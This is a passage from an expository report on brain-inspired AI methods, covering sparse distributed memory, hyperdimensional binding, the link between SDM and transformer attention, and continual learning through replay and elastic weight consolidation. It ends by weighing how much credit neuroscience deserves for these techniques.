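Kanerva also stored nine noisy versions of a picture of a circle, each with 20% of its 256 bits wrong. Given a tenth noisy version as a cue, the memory returned a nearly perfect circle after two readings, although it had never stored a clean one. The errors differed between copies and cancelled out, while the shared shape was reinforced. The memory can also store a sequence if each word is the address of the next, so a cue from the middle retrieves the words that follow.

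An SDM needs a lot of hardware for the amount it stores. In theory, a large SDM can hold about a tenth as many words as it has locations, if one wrong bit in a thousand is acceptable and the cues are exact. For practical use, Kanerva recommends storing only 1–5% as many words as there are locations. The million locations in the example have a billion counters between them, and at that load they would hold at most 50,000 words, or 50 million bits. Keeler (1988), in *Comparison Between Kanerva's SDM and Hopfield-type Neural Networks*, found that an SDM stores the same amount of information per connection as a Hopfield network, a well-known associative memory in which every unit is connected to every other. The advantage of an SDM is that it can hold more words if locations are added, whereas the number of words a Hopfield network can hold is limited to a fraction of the number of bits in each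 word.

SDM learns locally, since each counter changes according to the activity of its own location and one bit of the word. It also resembles the circuit in the cortex of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The very numerous granule cells there could be the hard locations. Their long fibres run to the Purkinje cells, which could do the summing and thresholding. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, consider the match strong but list several gaps. For example, real granule cells receive few inputs, whereas Kanerva's locations compare the whole address, and SDM doesn't explain how Purkinje cells store time intervals. On the first test, whether the brain does it, SDM is therefore a plausible theory of one circuit. It is less convincing as a model of long-term memory in general, which is what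 Kanerva set out to build.

### Binding: which colour goes with which shape

SDM stores whole patterns, but a pattern also has to represent things with parts. Suppose there are vectors for red, blue, circle and square, and a scene contains a red circle and a blue square. Adding up the four vectors gives exactly the same result as for a blue circle and a red square. Neuroscientists call the general difficulty the binding problem. Tony Plate, Ross Gayler and Kanerva developed solutions from the 1990s onwards, known as vector symbolic architectures or hyperdimensional computing. They represent everything by hypervectors, which have thousands of components, and combine them with three operations:

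- **Bundling** adds vectors component by component. The result is similar to each of them.
- **Binding** combines two vectors into one that records their pairing and is similar to neither. In one common version it multiplies them component by component. Plate used a different operation, circular convolution.
- **Permutation** rearranges the components of a vector in a fixed way, such as moving each one place along. This can mark order, which addition and multiplication ignore. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get different vectors if the first word is shifted twice and the second once before they are added.

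For the scene with two shapes, let $R$, $B$, $C$ and $Q$ be random vectors for red, blue, circle and square, each with 10,000 components of +1 or −1. The vector for the scene is

$$S = R\odot C + B\odot Q$$

where $\odot$ is multiplication component by component. To find the colour of the circle, one multiplies the scene by $C$. Every component of $C$ times itself is 1, so $C$ cancels out of the first pair:

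$$S\odot C = R + B\odot Q\odot C$$

The answer is red plus a vector that resembles none of the known vectors. To identify red, the system compares the answer with each known vector by multiplying corresponding components, adding up the products and dividing by 10,000. The match with red is 1, give or take about 0.01, and the match with blue is 0, give or take about 0.014. An associative memory such as an SDM can do this last step, because it is designed to find the clean version of a noisy vector.

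The noise stays small because unrelated random vectors agree and disagree about equally often. The sum of 10,000 random products of +1 or −1 is typically only about 100 away from zero, which is 1% of the 10,000 for a perfect match. With $K$ pairs in the bundle, the noise grows to roughly $\sqrt{K/10{,}000}$, while the right answer still has a match of 1. With 1,000 candidates in the list, errors are very rare at 200 pairs. At 500 pairs, about one answer in eight is wrong because one of the 999 wrong candidates happens to match better. At 1,000 pairs, about half the answers are wrong. The number of pairs a bundle can hold grows roughly in proportion to the length of the vectors.

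The algebra is simple, but someone must first assign the vectors. If they are random, the vector for orange is no more like the one for red than the one for blue, and the system cannot detect a circle in a new photograph. There is little direct evidence that neurons bind in this way rather than by one of the rival mechanisms in Leon's survey. LLMs learn yet another way of binding during training. The model adds a tag to its vectors for a thing and its property so that it can match them later, wherever they appear in the text.

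### The resemblance to transformer attention

Attention is the operation by which a transformer brings together information from different parts of a text. Each token has a key $k_i$, which works like an address, and a value $v_i$, which is what it contributes. The token that is collecting information has a query $q$. The output is an average of the values, weighted by how well the keys match the query:

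$$\frac{\sum_i e^{\beta\,k_i\cdot q}\;v_i}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,k_i\cdot q}}$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how much more weight the best matches get than the others. Bricken and Pehlevan showed that reading from an SDM gives nearly the same formula. Their argument has three steps.

The first step is to count votes by word instead of by location. Each stored word has a copy in every location near its address, so its weight in a reading is the number of locations that are near both its address and the cue. The second step is to find how this number depends on the Hamming distance $d$ between the address and the cue. It falls approximately exponentially, so the weight is about $c_1e^{-c_2d}$. In the 1,000-bit example, the number is about 1,000 at a distance of 0, 280 at 100 and 100 at 200, so each additional 100 bits divides it by roughly three or four.

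The third step replaces distance with the product $k_i\cdot q$ that attention uses. For vectors of $n$ components scaled to a length of 1, the two are related by

$$d=\frac{n}{2}\,(1-k_i\cdot q)$$

Substituting this makes each weight proportional to $e^{\beta\,k_i\cdot q}$, with $\beta = c_2n/2$. Dividing by the sum of the weights then gives the attention formula, where the keys are the addresses of the stored words and the values are the words themselves.

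This requires keys and queries of length 1, which standard transformers only approximate, and a $\beta$ that suits the radius of the memory. The hard locations must also cover the relevant part of the space well. The exponential is accurate only for stored words fairly close to the cue. SDM gives zero weight to words beyond twice the radius, whereas attention always gives every word some weight.

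To see whether trained transformers meet these conditions, Bricken and Pehlevan looked at a variant that does scale its keys and queries to length 1. On five translation tasks, it learned values of $\beta$ between about 10 and 25. These fall among the values for SDMs designed for different purposes, such as tolerating noisy cues or holding as many words as possible. Rougher estimates for GPT-2, an early language model, mostly agreed. The agreement is fairly loose, though, because the different purposes allow a wide range of values and the calculations assume random patterns.

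The mathematical connection is real, but it is weak evidence about where good ideas in AI come from. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014 to improve machine translation, and they did not derive it from SDM. Before the SDM result, other researchers had shown that a modern version of the Hopfield network can also be turned into attention. Many memories that compare a cue with stored items and strongly favour the closest ones will probably resemble attention. The similarity also leaves out much of what makes a transformer useful, because a transformer learns its keys and values by backpropagation and stacks many layers of attention, while a standard SDM has random addresses and a single layer.

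This kind of theory would be more convincing if it led to better transformers. Bricken and Pehlevan point out that the theory favours scaling keys and queries to equal length. This seems to help, but other researchers had published the method a year earlier. Bricken and Pehlevan also trained a version of GPT-2 with scaled values, and its performance did not change.

### A network that forgets less

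Two years later, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) used SDM to build a network in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*. They started from an ordinary network with one hidden layer, which already looks much like an SDM. The weights into each hidden unit are its address, and the weights out of it are its contents. They then kept only the 10 most active hidden units for each input, scaled the inputs and weights to a length of 1, allowed only positive weights, and removed the bias terms, the constants that networks usually add to each unit's input. A new task should then change only the few units whose addresses are closest to its inputs.

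Units that never become active are a problem for such networks because they learn nothing. Bricken and colleagues borrowed a solution from brain development, where the chemical GABA first excites young neurons and later inhibits them. Their network lets all its units be active at the start of training, then gradually reduces the number to 10. Unlike Kanerva's memory, the network learns its addresses, using backpropagation.

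The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks learned two classes at a time, without seeing earlier photographs again, and then had to choose among all ten. Two of the competing methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and memory aware synapses (MAS), discourage changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Both must be told when one task ends and the next begins. The FlyModel, which another team based on the smell circuit of the fruit fly, is a variant of SDM with fixed addresses. All the networks had 10,000 hidden units.

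| Network | Needs to know when the task changes | Correct on all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 21% |
| Ordinary with EWC | Yes | 65% |
| Ordinary with MAS | Yes | 67% |
| SDM network | No | 71% |
| FlyModel | No | 82% |
| SDM network with EWC | Yes | 86% |
| Trained on all ten classes at once | – | 93% |

This is one of the better results for a brain-inspired mechanism. Bricken and colleagues tuned the competing methods until they did better than in earlier publications, and their ablations show what the gain depends on. A smaller version of the network, with 1,000 hidden units, got 63% right. Without scaling to a length of 1, or with bias terms put back, it got 20%, which is what a network scores if it remembers only the last two classes. When trained with Adam, a standard method for adjusting the step size, it got 23%. It still got 57% without the rule against negative weights,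 so Bricken and colleagues overstate that rule's importance when they call every component necessary.

They also tried Numenta's dendrite network on a similar test with handwritten digits, where it had to choose among all the classes and was no longer told which task it was doing. It did badly, which fits Bain's finding that the dendrites contributed little.

The SDM network needed a lot of preparation. A separate network, trained on the large ImageNet collection and then frozen, reduced each photograph to 256 numbers. The SDM network itself also trained on ImageNet before it saw the ten classes. Removing either step lowered the scores but did not change the ranking. When Bricken and colleagues trained SDM layers together with the network that processed the images, many units became permanently inactive and the system failed to learn continually. The units have to spread out over the data,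 which they cannot do while the representation keeps changing. Deep networks learn by changing the representations in all their layers, so this is a serious obstacle to using the method at scale. The experiment also left out methods that show the network old examples again.

### Spaun: one model for eight tasks

The most ambitious use of binding is Spaun, a simulated brain with 2.5 million neurons that communicate by electrical pulses, as real neurons do. It takes images of digits as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm (Eliasmith, 2012, *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*). Its parts correspond to areas of the cortex and to the basal ganglia, deeper structures that help select actions. An image of a letter and a number specifies which of eight tasks to do, and the basal ganglia then direct information between the parts. The tasks include copying a digit in the same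 handwriting, counting, remembering a list, learning which of three choices gives the most reward, and completing a number pattern.

Spaun stores a list by binding each digit to a vector for its position and adding up the results. For the list 4, 2, the memory is roughly FOUR ⊗ P1 + TWO ⊗ P2, where ⊗ is Plate's circular convolution. It recalls the list by undoing the binding for each position. Like people, Spaun recalled the first and last items better than those in between. In one comparison, 17 of 22 human averages fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. On number patterns modelled on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, Spaun had an adjusted score of 88%, compared with 89% for people on similar items.

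Spaun passes the second test, because one model performs eight different tasks without modification. It was less successful as a learning system. It recognized 94% of handwritten digits, although conventional networks had passed 99% years earlier. Eliasmith's team calculated most of the connection weights in advance by optimization, and the weights change only during the three-choice task. The team acknowledges that Spaun cannot learn completely new tasks and that its concepts are largely limited to the digits from 0 to 9. They built Spaun to explain how brain activity could produce behaviour. They did not compare it with a conventional network trained on the same eight tasks, so the study cannot show that binding gives a machine an advantage.

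### Raven's matrices

Raven's matrix puzzles provide a more direct comparison. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing, and the solver has to work out the pattern and pick the missing panel from a set of candidates. In RAVEN, a computer-generated version, a separate rule controls each attribute, such as the number, size or colour of the shapes. Each rule makes its attribute stay constant, change by a regular step, follow addition or subtraction, or take the same three values in a different order in each row.

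*A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) combines hypervectors with a conventional vision network. The network learns to turn each panel into a 512-component vector that bundles one vector for each object. Each object's vector binds its type, size, colour and position. The system finds the closest matches among the 6,600 possible combinations and uses them to estimate how likely each attribute value is.

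The system then represents these values in a second set of vectors that support arithmetic. It encodes a number $v$ as $v$ copies of a base vector $e$ bound together, written $e^v$. Binding the vectors for two numbers gives the vector for their sum, as in $e^{2}\odot e^{3}=e^{5}$. To test the addition rule, the system binds the vectors for the first two panels of a row and checks whether the result matches the third. If the vision network's output is uncertain, the vector is a weighted mixture of the possible numbers, and one operation handles all the combinations together. On the largest grids, the reasoning took 63 minutes for 2,000 puzzles, whereas an earlier system's exhaustive search took 10.7 days, with nearly the same accuracy.

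The full system solved 87.7% of the puzzles in RAVEN, compared with about 87.2% for the best deep network tested. On I-RAVEN, a corrected version in which the answer can't be worked out from the candidates alone, it solved 88.1%, compared with about 84%. These are small leads for a system with so much built in by hand. Hersche and colleagues specified the attributes, their possible values and a vector formula for every rule. Only the vision network was trained, and it was given the correct rules during training. The version that bound all the attributes by multiplication could not recognize objects with new combinations of attribute values, although binding is supposed to handle such combinations well. A modified encoding reached up to 72% accuracy.

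*Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that learns the formulas. Every rule has the same general form, a product of three vectors divided by a product of three others, and training determines which panels go where. Given the attributes as labels instead of images, the system solved 84.1% of I-RAVEN with about 5,000 trained weights. A plain network with 300,000 weights solved 87.1%, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, solved 86.5%.

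The advantage appeared when a familiar rule was applied to an attribute that had never followed it in training. The system with learned formulas then solved 98.8–100% of the puzzles, GPT-3 66–95% and the plain network 15–75%. But the vector system applies the same formulas to all attributes, while the plain network had a separate part for each, so it couldn't apply a rule learned for colour to size. The result shows the value of sharing rules across attributes, but not that sharing them requires hypervectors, so the third test remains open.

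Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem in many steps, are stronger competitors. In 2025, Giacomo Camposampiero, Hersche and others gave OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 the same kind of puzzles as text. The models solved 86.6% and 80.6% of I-RAVEN, and a successor to the system with learned formulas solved 98.6%. On a version with longer rows, a much larger range of values, irrelevant attributes and uncertain readings, the two models fell to 17.0% and 23.2%, while the vector system still solved 88.0%. The harder version suits the vector system, which was designed to handle uncertain attribute values. LLMs have also improved a great deal since these two models, so the gap may no longer exist. The vector system is far smaller and clearly more efficient for puzzles of this kind. But it works because its designers knew which attributes a panel has and the general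 form of its rules, and for most problems outside a puzzle generator, nobody can supply that knowledge in advance.

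## Memory consolidation and replay

The SDM network forgets less because different inputs change different units, but this separation also limits generalization. A network can apply what it learns about robins to sparrows only if both activate some of the same units. For this reason, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, doubted that reducing overlap was a complete solution to forgetting. They proposed that the brain has two memory systems, one that stores experiences separately and one that combines them.

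### A fast store and a slow learner

Complementary learning systems (CLS) theory explains why the hippocampus learns fast and the neocortex slowly. The hippocampus stores each experience as a sparse pattern that overlaps little with others. The neocortex uses overlapping patterns and changes its connections only a little each time. Replay presents the neocortex with new memories mixed with other experiences, and consolidation is the accumulated result of the small changes that follow.

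The neocortex has to learn slowly because a single experience is a poor guide to what is generally true. For example, a learner might estimate an average $m$ by moving it a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards each new observation $x$:

$$m \leftarrow m + \varepsilon\,(x-m)$$

In the long run, the typical error of the estimate is $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(2-\varepsilon)}$ times the spread of the observations. This is 58% of the spread with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 7% with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But the learner with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ hardly changes after one event, which is dangerous if the event matters. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016), which updates the theory, gives the example of meeting a lion at a watering hole. In the theory, the hippocampus remembers such events.

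Slow learning alone doesn't prevent forgetting, because many small steps in one direction add up. McClelland and colleagues showed this with a small network that had learned facts about eight plants and animals by backpropagation. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it only on the penguin, it learned quickly but began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they could swim but not fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the earlier facts, learning took much longer but did very little damage to what the network had already learned.

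People don't forget as badly as such networks. In a classic experiment, people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same cues with different words. Afterward, they could still recall more than half of the first list. A network that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained in 1989 lost practically the whole first list before it got a single answer right on the second.

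### Evidence from amnesia and from resting rats

In the 1950s, a surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampal system on both sides of the brain in a patient known as H.M. Afterwards, H.M. had great difficulty remembering new events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but he seemed to have kept older memories and normal intelligence. McClelland and colleagues report that in some severe cases, such loss of earlier memories extends back 15 years or more.

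Experiments on animals are more informative because the researcher controls when learning and damage happen. In two studies of rats, damage to the hippocampus within a day of an experience reduced later performance to chance, while damage after a longer delay left much more of the memory intact. Fading alone would have made the older memories worse, so they must have changed in a way that made them depend less on the hippocampus.

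Recordings from rats suggest that replay in the hippocampus may cause the change. Place cells are hippocampal neurons that each fire when a rat is at a particular location. When the rat later rests or sleeps, the cells fire again in the order of a recent route, about 20 times faster. These replays occur during short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. Kumaran and colleagues cite studies in which related patterns appeared in the entorhinal cortex and in more distant parts of the neocortex. Disrupting the ripples impairs consolidation in rats, so the ripples probably help cause it.

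This is good evidence that replay happens and helps new memories last, but much weaker evidence that it protects old memories from new ones, which is the part of the theory that matters most for continual learning. Kumaran and colleagues describe the choice of memories to mix with a new one as an open question. Replay favours routes that led to rewards and can join pieces of different routes into shortcuts the rat has never taken, so it might be as important for planning as for consolidation.

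The amnesia evidence is disputed too. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch argued in 1997 that detailed memories of episodes always depend on the hippocampus, and that only more general knowledge becomes independent of it.

Experiments have also changed the theory. Rats took several weeks to learn where in an arena to find food after tasting each of six flavours. They then learned the locations for two new flavours in one trial each, and still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. They did not learn this quickly in a new arena. The neocortex can therefore learn quickly when new information fits what the animal already knows. McClelland later found the same in artificial networks. A network quickly learned about a new bird that flies without losing earlier knowledge, but learning about a bird that swims instead required mixing the new examples with old ones.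 Kumaran and colleagues now say that cortical learning is not always slow, and that its speed depends on prior knowledge.

### Experience replay in the Atari agent

The best-known machine version of replay is in the deep Q-network (DQN), a program from DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), reported that it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. The network computes $Q(s,a)$, a prediction of the total future reward if the program takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later rewards counting for less. Training repeats four steps:

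1. The program usually takes the action with the highest predicted value, and sometimes a random one.
2. It saves the experience $(s, a, r, s')$, meaning the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, in a buffer that holds the most recent million.
3. It draws a small batch of experiences at random from the buffer.
4. It uses backpropagation to reduce the squared error on the batch:

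$$\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\Big]^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The network learns from its own prediction for the next situation, which could easily make training unstable. To prevent this, the program computes that prediction with an older copy of the weights, $\theta^-$, called the target network, and updates the copy only occasionally.

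Without a buffer, the network would learn from each moment of play as it happened. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a long stretch in one corner of the screen would adjust all the weights to suit that corner. Sampling at random from the buffer breaks up these runs and lets the network learn from each experience many times.

Mnih and colleagues tested replay and the target network separately on five games. They trained each version for ten million frames at three learning rates and reported the best average score. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rounded results:

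| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Without replay, the program scored between 3% and 39% of what it scored with it. This comparison isolates the effect of replay much better than most in this field, because the same network played the same games and only replay differed. Later work got better results by replaying surprising experiences more often instead of choosing them at random, which resembles the bias towards important events in rats' replay.

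However, the buffer does a different job from the hippocampus in CLS theory. It makes learning a single game stable, but it doesn't preserve old skills once the experiences behind them have dropped out of the buffer. When DeepMind researchers later had a similar agent play ten games in turn, without further protection against forgetting, it never learned to play more than one.

Agents can also learn stably without replay. In 2016, another DeepMind team achieved this by running many copies of the agent in parallel, so that the network always learned from a mixture of situations. PPO, which Parr describes as the most popular method in late 2025, also discards its experiences soon after using them. Replay is most valuable when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a robot or an animal. Replay also takes up memory. *ARROW* (2026), a study of continual learning in agents that predict the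 results of their actions, notes that such systems often store millions of large samples.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted to avoid storing old data, because a buffer has to grow with the number of tasks. They were inspired by a different kind of consolidation, which happens at individual connections between neurons. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the small spines that receive signals on its neurons grow, and they stay enlarged while it learns other things. If researchers shrink those spines, the mouse loses the skill.

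Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which the SDM experiments used as a competitor, imitates this by making important weights harder to change. After training on task A has produced the weights $\theta^*_A$, the network learns task B by minimizing

$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error on task B. The second pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the pull. $F_i$, the stiffness of each spring, comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output on task A depends on that weight.

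For example, in a network with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ trained on half the squared error, $F_i$ is the average of $x_i^2$ on task A. If task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), training from zero gives weights of (1, 0), with $F_1=1$ and $F_2=0$. Task B then requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 1). Ordinary training lowers both weights equally, to (0.5, −0.5), and the output on A falls to 0.5. EWC penalizes changes to the first weight but not the second, so training ends at (1, −1) and the network gets both tasks right.

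EWC does worse on the example of forgetting from the start of this report, where task A requires an output of 1 for both inputs together and task B an output of 0 for the first input alone. After training on task A, both weights are 0.5 and their springs are equally stiff. With $\lambda=1$, EWC then moves the weights to (0.25, 0.5), so the network outputs 0.75 on A instead of 1 and 0.25 on B instead of 0. Changing $\lambda$ only moves the error from one task to the other. The weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks, but EWC can't find them because it treats each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the two weights, and an off-diagonal entry in the full Fisher matrix represents this dependence. EWC ignores the off-diagonal entries because a network with a million weights would have about a trillion of them.

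Kirkpatrick and colleagues still got good results with EWC. A network trained with it learned a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, with only a modest rise in errors. In the ten-game experiment, where the maximum score was 10, agents with ordinary training stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several games. However, randomly changing weights with low values of $F$ hurt the agent's play, so $F$ underestimated how much some weights mattered.

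Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2018 that Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method counts early tasks more than once when there are three or more tasks, because it adds a new set of springs after each one. The weights after task B already reflect the pull of task A, so a single set of springs around the latest weights is enough. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that most researchers also compute $F$ more crudely than they should. On five tasks, each with two classes of photographs, a network got 69.5% right without EWC, 83.4% with the version in popular software libraries and 84.9% with an exact calculation, so the cruder calculation lost some accuracy but kept most of EWC's benefit.

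The more serious weakness appears when the network isn't told which task it is doing. In van de Ven's test, it was told which two classes to choose between. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), an earlier paper by van de Ven and Andreas Tolias, compared the two situations using handwritten digits split into five pairs. EWC got 98.6% right when the network was told the pair. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, EWC got 20.0% and an unprotected network got 19.9%, because both had learned to answer with one of the last two digits. EWC can only preserve what a network has learned, and this network had never been trained on 0s and 9s together, so it had never learned to tell them apart.

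EWC doesn't always fail this way. In Bricken and colleagues' experiments, which also didn't tell the network which task it was being tested on, EWC did far better than ordinary training when the network was well prepared. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent did nearly as well when it had to work out which game it was playing as when it was told, though Atari games are easy to tell apart.

### Replaying generated memories

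A network that has to choose among all the classes must train on old and new ones together, which replay makes possible. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), Hanul Shin, Jung Kwon Lee and colleagues avoided storing the old examples by training a second network to imitate them. Their system has a generator, which makes images, and a solver, which classifies them. Before each new task, the system saves a copy of both. The saved generator produces images like those of earlier tasks, and the saved solver labels them. A new generator and solver then train on these images mixed with real ones from the new task.

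Generative replay worked well on digits. In van de Ven and Tolias's ten-digit test, a network using it classified 90.8% of images correctly, compared with 97.9% for a network trained on all the digits at once. Photographs are much harder to generate. Each generator also learns partly from its predecessor's output, so errors build up from task to task.

Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias tried to fix this in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020). They built the generator into the classifier as a set of backward connections, much as the brain might replay memories through its existing feedback pathways. Their network generated the activity of its middle layers instead of complete images, because the brain probably doesn't replay memories all the way down to the retina. They also let the network choose which class to replay, and switched off a different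 random set of generating units for each class to reduce interference.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which the network learned ten classes at a time. Standard generative replay was hardly better than no protection against forgetting. The new version got roughly 20% right, and about a third when they added a weight-protection method similar to EWC. A network trained on all the classes at once got about half right. In van de Ven's later comparisons, methods that kept a few real photographs of each class did better than the new version. The early layers had been trained on other photographs beforehand and were then kept fixed, much as in the SDM experiments.

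Storing a few real examples generally works surprisingly well compared with other methods. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Arslan Chaudhry, Marcus Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) found that a network that trained on a handful of saved examples along with each new batch outperformed methods designed specifically for continual learning. Saving even one example per class helped.

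### Memory in language models

Plain replay also works for large language models. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Adam Ibrahim, Benjamin Thérien and colleagues (2024) continued training a model with 10 billion weights on a new collection of English text. By mixing in 5% old text and adjusting the learning rate, they matched a model trained from scratch on both collections, with much less computation. A change from English to German, which they tested on a smaller model, needed about 25% old text. Developers usually have the old training data, so they rarely face the problem that generative replay was meant to solve.

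Some researchers want a model that keeps learning while people use it. In *Titans* (2024), Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google added a small network whose weights change as the model reads. It learns to produce a value $v_t$ from a key $k_t$ for each token, the same kind of pairs that attention uses. Its weights $M$ change according to

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\|M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\|^2,\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1}+S_t$$

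The gradient $\nabla$ is large when the memory predicts badly, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The term $\eta_tS_{t-1}$ carries some of the surprise over to later tokens, and $\alpha_t$ controls how fast the memory forgets. Behrouz and colleagues reported that the system could find facts in texts of more than two million tokens and beat standard transformers of the same size, at sizes up to 760 million weights. In their ablations, removing forgetting hurt performance most.

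Gavriel Di Nepi, Federico Siciliano and Fabrizio Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Google's Titans system for *Titans Revisited* because Google hadn't released the code. In their tests on filling in missing words, forecasting and recommendations, the memory consistently improved on attention alone, but the complete system didn't always beat established methods. Titans also has little to do with consolidation as CLS theory describes it, because its memory starts afresh with each text and nothing moves from it into the model's permanent weights.

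*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Meisam Razaviyayn and colleagues, comes closer. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Its design, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks, some of which update every few tokens and others much less often, so that knowledge can persist for different lengths of time. With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged about 57% on a set of common-sense and language tests, compared with about 52% for a standard transformer. Titans also scored about 57%, so having more speeds added little on these tests, which mostly don't measure forgetting.

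Changing only a small part of the network seems more promising. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), from researchers at Meta, describes a model with a large table of memory slots. Training on new facts changes only the slots that the model uses much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Ordinary fine-tuning on the facts cut the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%, and LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights, cut it by 71%. Changing only the selected slots cut it by 11%, and the model learned as much new information. Most brain-inspired work lacks this kind of controlled comparison. The method draws on sparse codes as much as on consolidation.

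Other systems leave the weights unchanged and reorganize an agent's written notes while it is idle, which some developers call sleep. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents, let a model study a document before any questions arrived and write down conclusions that might be useful. On mathematics problems, the model then needed about a fifth as much computation at question time for the same accuracy. Some of that computation had simply been done earlier, but when several questions shared a document, the average cost per question still fell by a factor of 2.5. The benefit was greatest for questions that were easy to predict from the document.

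Simpler methods are hard to beat at remembering past conversations. *Mem0* (Chhikara et al., 2025) extracts facts from conversations and then adds, updates or deletes entries in a memory. It got about 67% right on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, and a version that also stored relations between facts got 68%. Giving the model the entire conversation got about 73%, although it was slower and far more expensive. Letta, a competitor of Mem0, then reported 74% for an agent that just saved the conversations as files and searched them. The conversations are short enough to fit in a modern context window, so the test doesn't measure how well these methods would work after years of use. But the results don't support the idea that an agent's memories need elaborate consolidation.

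CLS theory itself offers a better argument for retrieval, because it gives the hippocampus a role in recall as well as in training the neocortex. *Latent learning* (2025), co-authored by McClelland, examines facts that a model learns but can't use in a new way. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer what B is. Models could use the relevant training example much more flexibly when it was put back into the context window. The experiments supplied the right example automatically, so they show what good retrieval could achieve, but not how to find the example.

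Newer brain-inspired language models also combine retrieval with replay. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) describes a "hippocampal" module with two buffers, one for recent text and one for a long-term sample. The model trains on text from both to predict the next token, and it replays more when it starts to forget earlier tasks. Apart from that adjustment, this is the plain replay that engineers use without the biological terms.

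### How much credit neuroscience deserves

People often cite replay as the clearest case of neuroscience helping AI. Mnih and colleagues call experience replay "biologically inspired", and Kumaran told R&D World that complementary learning systems (CLS) theory had inspired parts of the Atari agent. Kumaran and Hassabis worked on both the agent and the update of the theory, so they were well placed to know whether one had influenced the other. They also had a reason to favour this account, since DeepMind had long presented neuroscience as a guide to AI.

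But Mnih and colleagues also cite Long-Ji Lin, who had named and tested experience replay more than twenty years earlier. The abstract of Lin (1991), *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, presents it as a way to speed up slow learning methods. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, gives more detailed engineering reasons. Using an experience once and throwing it away is wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are costly. Lin also recommended replaying experiences in reverse order, so that credit for a reward spreads back quickly to the actions that led to it. He did so before David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported, in 2006, that the hippocampus of a rat replays routes backwards after a run.

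CLS theory came partly from AI, the field that later borrowed replay from it. McClelland and colleagues started from the fact that networks trained by backpropagation forget unless old and new examples are mixed, and used this to explain why the brain needs a hippocampus. The theory may well have encouraged DeepMind to take replay seriously, but replay was an old technique that was available without the theory.

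The same caution applies to conclusions about the brain. DeepMind (2017) hoped that the success of EWC would "give further weight" to the theory that the brain protects important connections. EWC's success shows that protecting important connections can reduce forgetting, but a brain could use a quite different method and forget just as little.

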